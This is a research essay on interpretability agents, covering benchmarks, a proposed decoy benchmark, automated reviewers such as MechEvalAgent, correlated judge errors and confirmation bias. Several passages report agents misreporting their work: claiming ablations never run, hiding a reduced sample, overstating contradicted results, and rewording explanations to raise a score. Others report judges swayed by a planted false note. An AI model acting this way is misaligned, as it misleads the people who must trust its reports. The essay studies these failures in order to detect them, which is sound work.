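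This model's mechanism isn't known by construction, so Khan and colleagues worked out the components' roles through experiments on 99 sums that the model solved correctly. Five attention heads bring the numbers to the last token, and an MLP in layer 20 helps with the calculation. The other four components, all in late layers, seem to promote the answer, but the model works almost as well without them.

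| Agent's language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's main mistake was to treat suggestive signals as causes. The MLP in layer 31 shows how this can happen. Under the logit lens, its output ranks the right answer among the top five tokens 57% of the time, but disabling the MLP lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Its output also favours the individual numbers and their partial sums, so the signal isn't specific to the answer. An agent that relied on the logit lens in the same way could report a name mover wherever it found a late head that favours the right name.

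Claude handled head 16.1 much better. The head attends mostly to C, and Claude first proposed that it was a main carrier of C. Disabling the head had no effect, so Claude rejected that idea and proposed that the head was a backup. That could have been an easy excuse for the failed test, but Claude tested it by disabling the two stronger C heads as well, and found that head 16.1 now mattered. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with those two heads disabled and 12% with all three disabled.

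### What carries over to large unfamiliar models?

Scores on small constructed models seem to be a poor guide to performance on large ones. Gemini had the best description score on the constructed models but by far the worst result on Llama, although the Llama case covers only one circuit.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models can serve as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. The evidence is less clear for agents. If a partly correct answer counts as half, Claude scored 0.90 on Llama and GPT-5.4 scored 0.75, both well above their results on the constructed models. Human raters judged the Llama descriptions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The higher scores may also reflect what the agents expected. Half of the Llama components are heads that fetch a number from earlier in the text, the best-known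 function of attention heads. An agent that guessed this function would often have been right, so the test can't distinguish an agent that investigates well from one that guesses correctly.

Some difficulties of interpreting large models barely arise in the constructed ones. Each constructed network has a single task, while a head in a large model may contribute to many. Khan and colleagues also told HYVE which components mattered, but an agent working on a new model might have to find them first.

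*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten later agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a different task. They had to find the feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents' choices separated the concept from similar texts almost as well as the experts' choices did, with a best score of 92.9 compared with 98.9. When the researchers used the features to steer the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

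The comparison with the expert features isn't quite fair, although the result looks like another example of the gap between suggestive and causal evidence. The agents' tool could measure only how strongly features responded to text, so the agents couldn't test steering before choosing. Some of the expert features came from public lists of features that people already used for steering. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence of a remaining weakness. They found that agents could design contrasts that ruled out misleading candidates, but often misread their measurements.

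### The missing benchmark

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested interpretability agents on a set of models that seem to fit a well-known explanation but work in some other way.

The closest evidence comes from *Pando*, in which Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some copies explained their decisions correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited a false rule. Agents that saw ten decisions with explanations predicted further decisions correctly 81.8% of the time when the explanations were true and 73.1% when they were false. On the copies trained to give false explanations, agents that saw no explanations predicted correctly about 75% of the time.

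The false explanations therefore did some harm. When agents saw them, 21.8% of the factors they mentioned came from the false rule, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. But the wrong idea came from the target model's words, whereas in projection it comes from the agent's memory. The agents also received fixed information and couldn't design experiments.

Physics benchmarks are closer in spirit. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) combines historical physics with invented laws, and treats a model's misapplication of real laws to an invented world as direct evidence about its reasoning. But such tests can easily be too hard to be useful. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), twelve models explored worlds with altered laws, without any task or hint, and only one made any discoveries. If nearly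 every agent fails, researchers can't tell whether familiar ideas misled the agents or the task was too hard.

The tools for building an interpretability version already exist. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count the numbers. They compiled the programs and used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 varied networks from each, all over 96% accurate. Researchers can therefore produce many networks with nearly the same behaviour but different mechanisms.

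### How a decoy benchmark could work

In a proposed design, researchers would build pairs of networks for each famous mechanism. Both networks in a pair would give the same answers on the agent's prompts, but the famous explanation would be true of one and false of the other, called the *decoy*.

For IOI, one model of the pair already exists. InterpBench includes a small transformer that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a simplified version of the published circuit, with duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover steps. The other model, the decoy, could solve the task by counting. Its attention heads would compute each name's share of the words so far, as frac_prevs does for "x", and an MLP would then choose the name with the smallest share above zero. The decoy would answer the usual sentences correctly, but none of its heads would attend specially to the right name and copy it.

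An agent might fail on the decoy because it expected a name mover, or because counting is hard to recognise. To separate these causes, researchers could give the agent the same network with every word replaced by a meaningless symbol. The weights and the right explanation would stay the same. If the agent reports a name mover, or any head that copies the answer, more often when it sees names, the familiar wording is misleading it. An agent might still recognise the task from its structure, so this comparison could underestimate projection.

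Researchers would have to check each pair before using it:

- *Same behaviour.* In some pairs, the two networks should agree on every permitted input, so that an agent can distinguish them only by looking inside.
- *No hidden copy of the famous mechanism.* InterpBench's training doesn't fix attention patterns, so a decoy could learn something like a name mover anyway. Researchers should measure every head and discard the decoy if one qualifies.
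- *A solvable problem.* Someone with the same tools as the agent should be able to find the true mechanism.

The benchmark should score agents against the built-in mechanism rather than rely on a faithfulness score, which Geng and colleagues found can be higher for the worse of two circuits. Huang and colleagues gave half marks for recovering the published part of an altered law and full marks only for the whole law. A similar scale would distinguish an agent that correctly says "this head gathers information about names" from one that adds "and copies the right name to the output".

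The main results would be how often an agent reports the famous mechanism in a decoy (a *false identification*) and how often it fails to report the mechanism where it is present (a *missed identification*). Both rates are necessary because an agent could avoid all missed identifications by always reporting an induction head, or all false identifications by never reporting one.

In an invented example, an agent reports the famous mechanism in 36 of 40 networks that have it and in 14 of 40 decoys. It therefore misses the mechanism in 10% of the networks that have it and falsely reports it in 35% of the decoys, although with only 40 decoys the underlying rate of false reports could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. The reliability of a positive report on a new model also depends on how common the mechanism is. About 91% of the agent's positive reports will be right if 80% of new models have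 the mechanism, but only about 39% will be if 20% have it.

The time and cost would be manageable. Most InterpBench models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. HYVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.76 per circuit, so testing it three times on each of 80 similar networks would cost about $420.

The networks would be small, so the benchmark should also include some that learned their mechanism through ordinary training. Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks are good candidates, because some contain an induction head and others predict just as well from context without one. Building a decoy as large as Llama-3-8B would be much harder. Zhong and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to follow chosen rules, but the training controlled only the model's decisions, not which components produced them.

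## Can reviewers or other agents catch the error?

Reviewers have a good chance of catching a projected circuit when the agent's report conflicts with its own code or results. They have much more trouble when the experiments are real and repeatable but would have given the same results under a different mechanism. Adding more agents as replicators or critics helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

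### An automated reviewer

Most reviewers of a paper read only the text. MechEvalAgent, a reviewing agent that Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Story is Not the Science*, also gets the plan, code and data behind a piece of interpretability research, and reruns the experiments. It runs on Claude Code and works through yes-or-no checklists under three headings:

- *Coherence*: whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the researcher followed the plan.
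- *Reproducibility*: whether the code runs, and whether a new session of the same model gets the same results without seeing the report.
- *Generalisability*: whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 pieces of research. Ten were replications by an agent of published work, including the IOI circuit and induction heads. Another ten were studies by an agent of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers produced the other ten. Human experts then went through the same checklists.

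MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items under each heading. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 more that they missed. It usually reviewed a piece of an agent's work in less than half an hour, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both reviews missed. The experts found 67 of MechEvalAgent's 118 failures, or 57%. If they found the same share of all failures, there were about 153, and both reviews missed about 15. But this assumes that the two reviews missed failures independently. If some errors are hard for anyone to see, the number missed is higher, and projection could easily be one of those errors.

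The agreement figures are also approximate. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each piece had only one expert reviewer. Some of the 51 extra failures came from different readings of the checklist, for instance on whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant.

Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average when the reviewing agent saw only the final report, or saw the code but couldn't run it. These restricted versions mostly marked too many items as failing rather than too few, so the problem was that they couldn't tell good work from bad, not simply that they were gullible.

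Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found the same pattern in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which examines systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. They asked a language model whether each project had a particular flaw, which half of them did. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting of good results, the share of flawed projects that it caught rose from 32% to 67%, with hardly any more false alarms.

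### What a rerun can and can't show

The IOI replication is the closest there is to a recorded case of projection. The agent's proposed circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit gap, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The published circuit keeps 87%. The agent still concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published work.

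That is plausible, but the agent's instructions also included the hypothesis to test, so the idea may not have come from memory. The hypothesis may even have been true, but the error was claiming that this evidence supported it.

Reading the code can also reveal that a reported experiment was never run. An earlier post, *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), describes a research agent that claimed to have run ablations when its code showed otherwise, and that presented non-causal checks as causal validation. Someone who read only the report would have had little reason to doubt either claim.

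Other failures appear only when someone compares numbers. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. The human expert noted only that the justification was insufficient. In the Acronyms replication, the agent measured its circuit on just the first 20 examples and didn't say so. MechEvalAgent detected this because its own run on the full dataset gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66. The human expert found no problem there.

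A rerun is much less useful when the experiment was sound but the interpretation was wrong. If an agent tests only a repeated block of 50 random tokens and mistakes a head that always attends 49 positions back for an induction head, every rerun will reproduce the numbers, and the conclusion will still seem to follow from them.

| What went wrong | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| The agent claimed an ablation that it never ran | Read the code |
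| The agent's own result contradicts its conclusion | Compare the report with the output |
| The agent used a few examples without disclosing it | Rerun the experiment on the full dataset |
| The agent measured where a head attends and added what it writes from the textbook | Ask which experiment supports each part of the label |
| The experiment can't separate the familiar mechanism from a look-alike | Think of the look-alike and run a different experiment |

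MechEvalAgent's checklist helps with the fourth row because one item covers whether tests confirm that every component behaves as hypothesized in the plan. But no item covers whether a rival mechanism would pass the same tests, which the last row requires.

The generalisability check could even make a projected label look more convincing. Induction heads are common in transformers, so a reviewer who looks for one in a second model will probably find one, but this would not be evidence about the first model. A correct account of an unusual mechanism, however, might not carry over to any other model.

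Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the limits of consistency checks on reported scientific results. A program traced every number in a report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, file and log all contained the same wrong result. A language model that audited the same work flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them.

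A reviewer that considers whether a result makes sense can catch errors that a consistency check can't, such as a made-up number that looks odd to someone who knows the subject. This may work less well for projection, because a projected circuit is what such a reviewer would expect to see.

### How much is agreement worth?

Another way to check an agent is to give several agents the same open-ended question, as Goodfire recommends. Goodfire considers it valuable replication if they all reach the same conclusion, but how valuable it is depends on whether the agents err independently.

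Suppose three agents each decide whether a model contains an induction head, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. But if 25 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared misreading, for example because the agents have read the same papers and choose the same weak test, all three are wrong together in about 25% of cases.

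| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is right | 70% | 70% |
| All three are right | 34% | 61% |
| All three are wrong | 2.7% | 25% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 93% | 71% |

When agents mostly share the same errors, their unanimous answer is barely more reliable than a single agent's, even though they agree far more often than agents with independent errors would. Adding more agents wouldn't help either, because ten agents with the shared misreading would still all be wrong a quarter of the time, while ten with independent errors would almost never all be wrong.

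The numbers above are invented, but several groups have measured how far language models share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

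Researchers often summarise this as an *effective number of votes*. If $n$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were considerably more independent.

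Newer models seem no better in this respect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

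The correlation between the agents' errors is about 0.78 in the invented example, higher than the measured 0.56. Using the measured value leads to much the same conclusion. With the same 30% error rate and the same kind of shared misreading, all three agents would be wrong in about 20% of cases, and a unanimous answer would be right about 73% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether using agents built on different models helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, found some benefit, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost none among the leading models, where the average correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding weaker open models to the panel roughly doubled the effective number of votes, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three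 leading models alone.

None of these studies involved interpretability. The models in them mostly judged fixed material, whereas interpretability agents can collect different evidence from one another. Goodfire reports that its agents usually take different experimental approaches. Agreement between agents should be stronger evidence when their experiments differ. If one agent changes the length of the repeated block and another swaps individual tokens, and both still find an induction head, they have ruled out different look-alikes, while three agents that all run the 50-token test have ruled out the same ones.

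Agents can also make the same error because they use the same data. Repeated runs of Haklay and colleagues' agent all start from the same 20 prompts, so they could all produce the same description, one that fails on ordinary text.

A reviewer can also use disagreement between two agents to find labels that need another experiment. Both agents may still be right, as they could be about the two sets of heads in Mamba-2.

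### Critics that have read the same papers

A critic agent reviews another agent's work instead of repeating it. Goodfire describes some critics that review finished experiments and others that watch a live experiment and step in when the agent takes a shortcut. Goodfire also uses a critic that runs on a different model from the agent it reviews. In one of its examples, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

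Such a critic is well suited to catching coding errors, because it can detect them without information about how the target model works. It may be less reliable at judging whether "name mover" is the right label, because it may have been trained on the same papers as the agent and be biased towards the same label. GPT-5, the judge in Haklay and colleagues' replication study, could itself recall part of the IOI circuit.

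The judge's task in that study might also have hidden an unfamiliar mechanism, because the judge had to match every explanation to one of the circuit's published roles. This makes sense for a replication study. But if an agent had correctly described something the original researchers missed, the judge would have had to assign it to the nearest published role.

Judge models can let their own knowledge override an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told models to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy barely changed when the replacement was an answer the judge already believed.

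GPT-5 did far better, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. A recent judge would therefore probably follow a correct answer key, even one that described a surprising mechanism. But there is no answer key for an unfamiliar model, so the judge has to rely on the agent's report, whatever tests it can run, and its own expectations.

Tools don't fully protect a judge from suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges the full record of an agent's work and let them run code and inspect the results. They added a false note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it, depending on the judge and the type of task.

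In between 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. These judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer, so asking a critic to be thorough may not be enough.

A label in an agent's report probably has less influence than an expert's note. When Brown and colleagues presented the false claim as one of the agent's own messages in the record of its work, the effect was about half as large. It was also usually easier to make a judge reject good work than accept bad work. But a critic that has read the literature may find the label "induction head" convincing without an outside expert.

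Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to report a fault after reading a note that asserted it than after reading one that asked it to check for it. A critic that is given only the measurements and asked what an attention head does should therefore be less biased than one that is first told the head is a name mover.

A report can influence a judge without being manipulative. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that when models judged answers about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did.

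A judge model may favor an explanation because its wording is familiar. Language models tend to prefer text by models from their own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that this text is also more predictable to them. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, but the study doesn't establish that predictability causes the preference. An explanation in the standard vocabulary of a famous circuit is probably more predictable than an accurate description of a new mechanism, so a judge could prefer it for the same reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

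### When the score favours the simpler account

A scorer can also favour familiar or simple explanations because of what it measures. The best illustration comes from a small project by Parkhamchuk and Payne for SPAR, an AI safety research programme. It concerns features, not circuits. They compared three ways of explaining features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

- Delphi, a standard library from the research group EleutherAI, shows a language model some text that activates the feature and asks for a description.
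- An agent formed hypotheses, wrote test sentences and could *steer* the model, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and watching how the output changes.
- Human interpretability researchers wrote explanations by hand after testing prompts and steering the model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the explanations. For *detection*, it used an explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature. For *fuzzing*, it used the explanation to predict which highlighted tokens activate the feature. The full average also includes a third score, based on text embeddings.

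| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The human explanations scored best for only one of the 27 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider them better by the criteria they had set beforehand, because the explanations covered weak activations and exceptions and described effects on the model's output. Such detailed qualifications seemed to confuse the scorer.

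Delphi's explanation for one feature was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human researcher had noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but this fuller explanation scored 59%. For another feature, the human explanation was that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This described the feature's effect on the output and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

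The agent learned little from its extra tools, partly because it focused on raising its score. In one run, it tested four theories, then stopped investigating and spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation, which raised the score by about 2%. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed effects on the output but didn't improve the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

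The low human scores have other possible causes. An explanation that doesn't help a reader predict when a feature is active may be a poor one, and a stronger scorer than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the details. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that some features have no clean explanation. The study covered 27 features from one layer of one model, which is too small a sample to determine the cause.

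The same problem could arise with circuits. A scoring system could reward "an induction head that copies the next word" over an accurate account of the induction heads in the IOI circuit, because the textbook description is shorter, more familiar and easier for a judge to apply. An agent that optimised for that score would learn to report the textbook description.

### What a human reviewer should ask to see

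A human reviewer with a couple of hours can't repeat everything an agent did, and may have the same expectations as the agent. Four things would make a projected label easier to spot:

1. *The hypotheses that the agent rejected, and the result that ruled out each one.* If every hypothesis was a version of the same familiar mechanism, the agent never really tested it. The reviewer should take these from the log, because an agent can invent a list of rejected ideas when it writes its report.
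2. *The failed runs.* These include crashed code, experiments with no effect and results that the agent explained away. If disabling a supposed name mover did nothing and the agent put this down to backup heads, the reviewer should check whether it ever tested for backup heads.
3. *The closed-book answer*, collected before the agent saw any data. If the final explanation is nearly the same, the reviewer should look for the measurement that confirmed it. Details that appear in both and that no experiment tested are the most suspicious.
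4. *The experiment that could have refuted the label.* The agent should be able to name a result that would have made it give up "induction head", and show that it ran the experiment. For the head that attends 49 positions back, this would be the test with a block of 30 tokens.

The last request is the quickest to check, and it covers the case that a rerun misses. If the agent has no such experiment, the reviewer can treat the label as an untested hypothesis and ask for the experiment before reviewing the rest of the report.

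## What reduces reliance on familiar explanations, and what does it cost?

Some changes to an agent's workflow make it less likely to settle on a wrong explanation, at least in games and simulated science. The evidence from interpretability agents is much more limited. These changes also have a drawback, because the knowledge that leads an agent to see a circuit that isn't there often also helps it recognise a real one.

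### What the literature gives an agent

Goodfire gives an example from genomics. A machine-learning specialist might notice that Evo 2, the DNA model, behaves differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, and see nothing remarkable in it. An agent would know that these are the three stop codons, which mark where a protein's instructions end. (This is an illustration, and the post doesn't describe a run in which it happened.)

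The interpretability literature also helps, because it contains warnings as well as famous mechanisms. An agent that has read about backup heads knows that disabling a head may have little effect even if the model uses it. One that has read about negative name movers knows to check the direction of a head's output. An agent without this reading might read known circuits into a new model less often, but it might also be misled more often by components that look alike and work differently.

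It can be hard to tell whether an agent's knowledge helped it make a discovery or supplied the answer. For example, Goodfire's agent found a ribosomal RNA feature in Evo 2 that a preprint had already described. The agent had the *E. coli* genome, in which the locations of the ribosomal RNA genes are known, so it could have found the feature by comparing features with those genes. But Goodfire's post doesn't say which language model ran the test, so readers can't check whether that model could have trained on the preprint.

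Goodfire could settle most of this with a few easy checks. It could ask the same language model, without giving it any data, which Evo 2 features are interesting. It could also shuffle the feature numbers and run the agent again. If the agent still found the feature, it must have picked it out from the data, though it might have got the idea of looking for ribosomal RNA from the preprint. Goodfire could use the log to help check for this by seeing whether the agent compared features with many kinds of gene or went straight to ribosomal RNA.

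Recall is a much less likely explanation for a similar result from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando. Their system found two of the four neurons that earlier researchers had identified by hand in a small model of Python code. A fixed statistical procedure chose the neurons by comparing their activity on 16 kinds of code, so a language model's memory couldn't have supplied the neuron numbers.

### Do language models test only to confirm?

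In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Only 6 of the 29 participants got it right on their first attempt. The others had mostly tested triples that fit their wrong guesses, though 15 of them found the rule later.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game. The model sees one triple and guesses the hidden rule, then proposes a new triple and learns whether it fits. This repeats for 45 rounds. In one example, the rule is that all the numbers are even, and the first triple is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, and tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fit the rule, so it keeps its guess.

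They measured confirmation bias with the ratio

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{tests that break the model's current guess}}{\text{tests that fit the model's current guess}}$$

counted over all games, up to the first correct guess in each. All eleven models scored below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly proposed triples that their own guess allowed. (Three Qwen models count twice, once with step-by-step reasoning switched on and once without.) Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

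Two changes to the prompt came from research on people. With *Think-in-Opposites*, the model is instructed to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. With *Dual-Goal*, two invented labels, DAX and MED, replace "fits" and "doesn't fit", and the model has to find the rule behind each. This gives it a reason to explore triples that don't fit its current guess.

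| Games in which the model found the rule | Six models with reasoning | Five models without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

Reasoning models gained a lot, but the strongest of them gained least. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73% to 78% with either prompt, and current models may have even less to gain. The ratio also predicts success imperfectly. When reasoning was switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

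Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the habit last without the special prompt. They trained two Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites. The larger model's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. The smaller model's rose from 21% to 35%, an increase close to what chance could produce.

The training carried over to new tasks, but unevenly. In the *Blicket test*, a model has to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. The larger model improved from 57% to 77%, and the smaller one hardly changed. On competition mathematics problems from AIME 2025, with up to five retries after a wrong answer, the smaller model's final accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The larger model's rose from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

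An interpretability agent could try to disprove its guess by testing inputs on which the supposed mechanism should do nothing. If it suspects an induction head, it could use random tokens with no repeats. An induction head would have nothing to match, but a head with a fixed offset of 49 tokens would still attend that far back.

Counting such tests would be a poor way to grade an agent, though. Repeating a block of 30 tokens also exposes the fixed-offset head, but it counts as a confirming test by this measure because an induction head should respond to it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection from later psychologists, who pointed out that a confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad. An agent's instructions should call for a test whose result could differ under another explanation, whether or not it is a confirming test.

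### Rival hypotheses and attempts at refutation

Another experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues suggests that having the right alternative available matters more than how the model tests it. They gave three reasoning models a list of rules that fitted the first triple, including the right one. With the ordinary prompt, the models found the rule within five guesses in 69% to 79% of games, compared with 21% to 41% in the full game. Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for the smallest model and by at most 2 for the others. The shorter game was easier in other ways, but Zhao and colleagues' agents also gave up a familiar physical law quickly once they had the altered one to compare it with.

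Making agents produce several hypotheses seems sensible. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing science with the same language models. A plain agent alternated between reasoning and experiments. A second version sampled four candidates whenever it needed a hypothesis and chose the most promising. A third had to run experiments designed to refute its hypothesis before it could submit an answer. The paper's own system, EpiCompass, also sampled four candidates, but it recorded which experiments supported or conflicted with each hypothesis and made the agent review the whole record before answering.

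The table shows the percentage of correct laws for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B, in that order.

| Procedure | Altered physical laws | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.6 / 37.7 / 66.5 | 64.2 / 87.7 / 69.1 |
| Four candidates | 49.9 / 40.3 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 80.2 / 70.4 |
| Attempted refutation | 53.7 / 44.2 / 66.5 | 75.3 / 70.4 / 67.9 |
| EpiCompass | 60.9 / 53.0 / 72.1 | 79.0 / 90.1 / 85.2 |

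On the altered laws, where the textbook answer is always wrong, sampling four candidates raised scores by up to 3 points and attempted refutation by up to 7. Results were mixed on the enzyme tasks, many of which follow textbook laws. Attempted refutation lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score there by 17 points, perhaps because the extra tests sometimes led the agent to abandon a familiar answer that was right. That can't fully explain the results, though, because the same procedure raised Flash-Lite's score on those tasks by 11 points.

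EpiCompass did best in every column. On the altered laws, it reduced the share of Flash-Lite's runs in which the agent saw a conflict but kept its hypothesis, from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which the agent searched too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Good records apparently help an agent drop a refuted explanation more than they help it think of a new one.

An agent required to propose at least one rival explanation from outside the literature may just reword a familiar mechanism, because it has read the same papers as everyone else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about using several models trained on similar literature, and recommends different data, starting assumptions and search methods. In interpretability, the rival could come from the network. A search for a second circuit, like Chen and colleagues', can find a candidate that no paper describes.

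Once the agent has real rival hypotheses, it can choose the experiment for which their predictions differ most. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A small language model proposes many hypotheses, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis and alternatives. The system then runs experiments chosen this way until one hypothesis is stable enough to refine. It needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods. It also uses equation-fitting software, so the choice of experiments may not explain the whole reduction.

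None of these results comes from interpretability. Haklay and colleagues' agent must list several hypotheses, but it also chose its own experiments, so their comparison with the one-shot system doesn't isolate the effect of listing hypotheses.

### Competing explanations for a feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system is the closest thing to a test of rival explanations in interpretability. It works like this:

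1. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label. This is the one-shot baseline.
2. The system writes test prompts and matched controls for the label, and runs them through the target model.
3. It scores the label on seven measures. These include how well a language model can use the label to predict which texts activate the feature, and how far the feature's activity differs between the prompts and the controls.
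4. It looks at the weakest scores and writes a revised label, which must differ from the earlier ones. It does this up to four times.
5. It ranks all the labels by their average position on the seven measures. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both.

A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe this as a consistent improvement over one-shot labels.

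The improvement may be much smaller than it looks, because each baseline label is compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied at random, a revised label would score highest 80% of the time. Compared with that 80%, Gemini and Claude gained almost nothing, and GPT-4o mini's revisions were worse than its first attempts. But 80% is too high a benchmark if the revised labels are near copies of one another, since their scores would then tend to be similar. If they were identical, a revised label would score highest only half the time by chance.

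The scores seem noisy. Two revised labels for the feature that responds to informal French were almost the same, and both mentioned informal French syntax, technology and troubleshooting. One label's prompts activated the feature more than its controls did, by 2.53 standard deviations, while the other's activated it less than its controls did, by 0.72. A fairer test would compare the baseline with only the system's final choice, on new prompts.

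The full procedure is fairly cheap. With GPT-4o mini it cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a one-shot label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4.

The controls can catch a label that is too broad, as they did for the French feature. They are less suited to catching projection, because the same language model writes all the revisions, and tests of the feature's causal effect are optional and don't normally count towards the ranking. The instructions also require the system to stop if a language model judges a feature unrelated to the topics under study. This rule is reasonable in a search for Spanish features, but in a search for induction heads it could discard evidence that a head does something else. The system saves a record of every rejection, which a reviewer should read.

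### Keeping the familiar answer away from the agent

Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, sees the list of standard roles only after it has finished testing its hypotheses. They delayed the list because seeing it early could limit the agent's reasoning to the roles on it. Their ablations removed the observation or validation stage but kept the list at the end, so they don't measure how much the delay helps.

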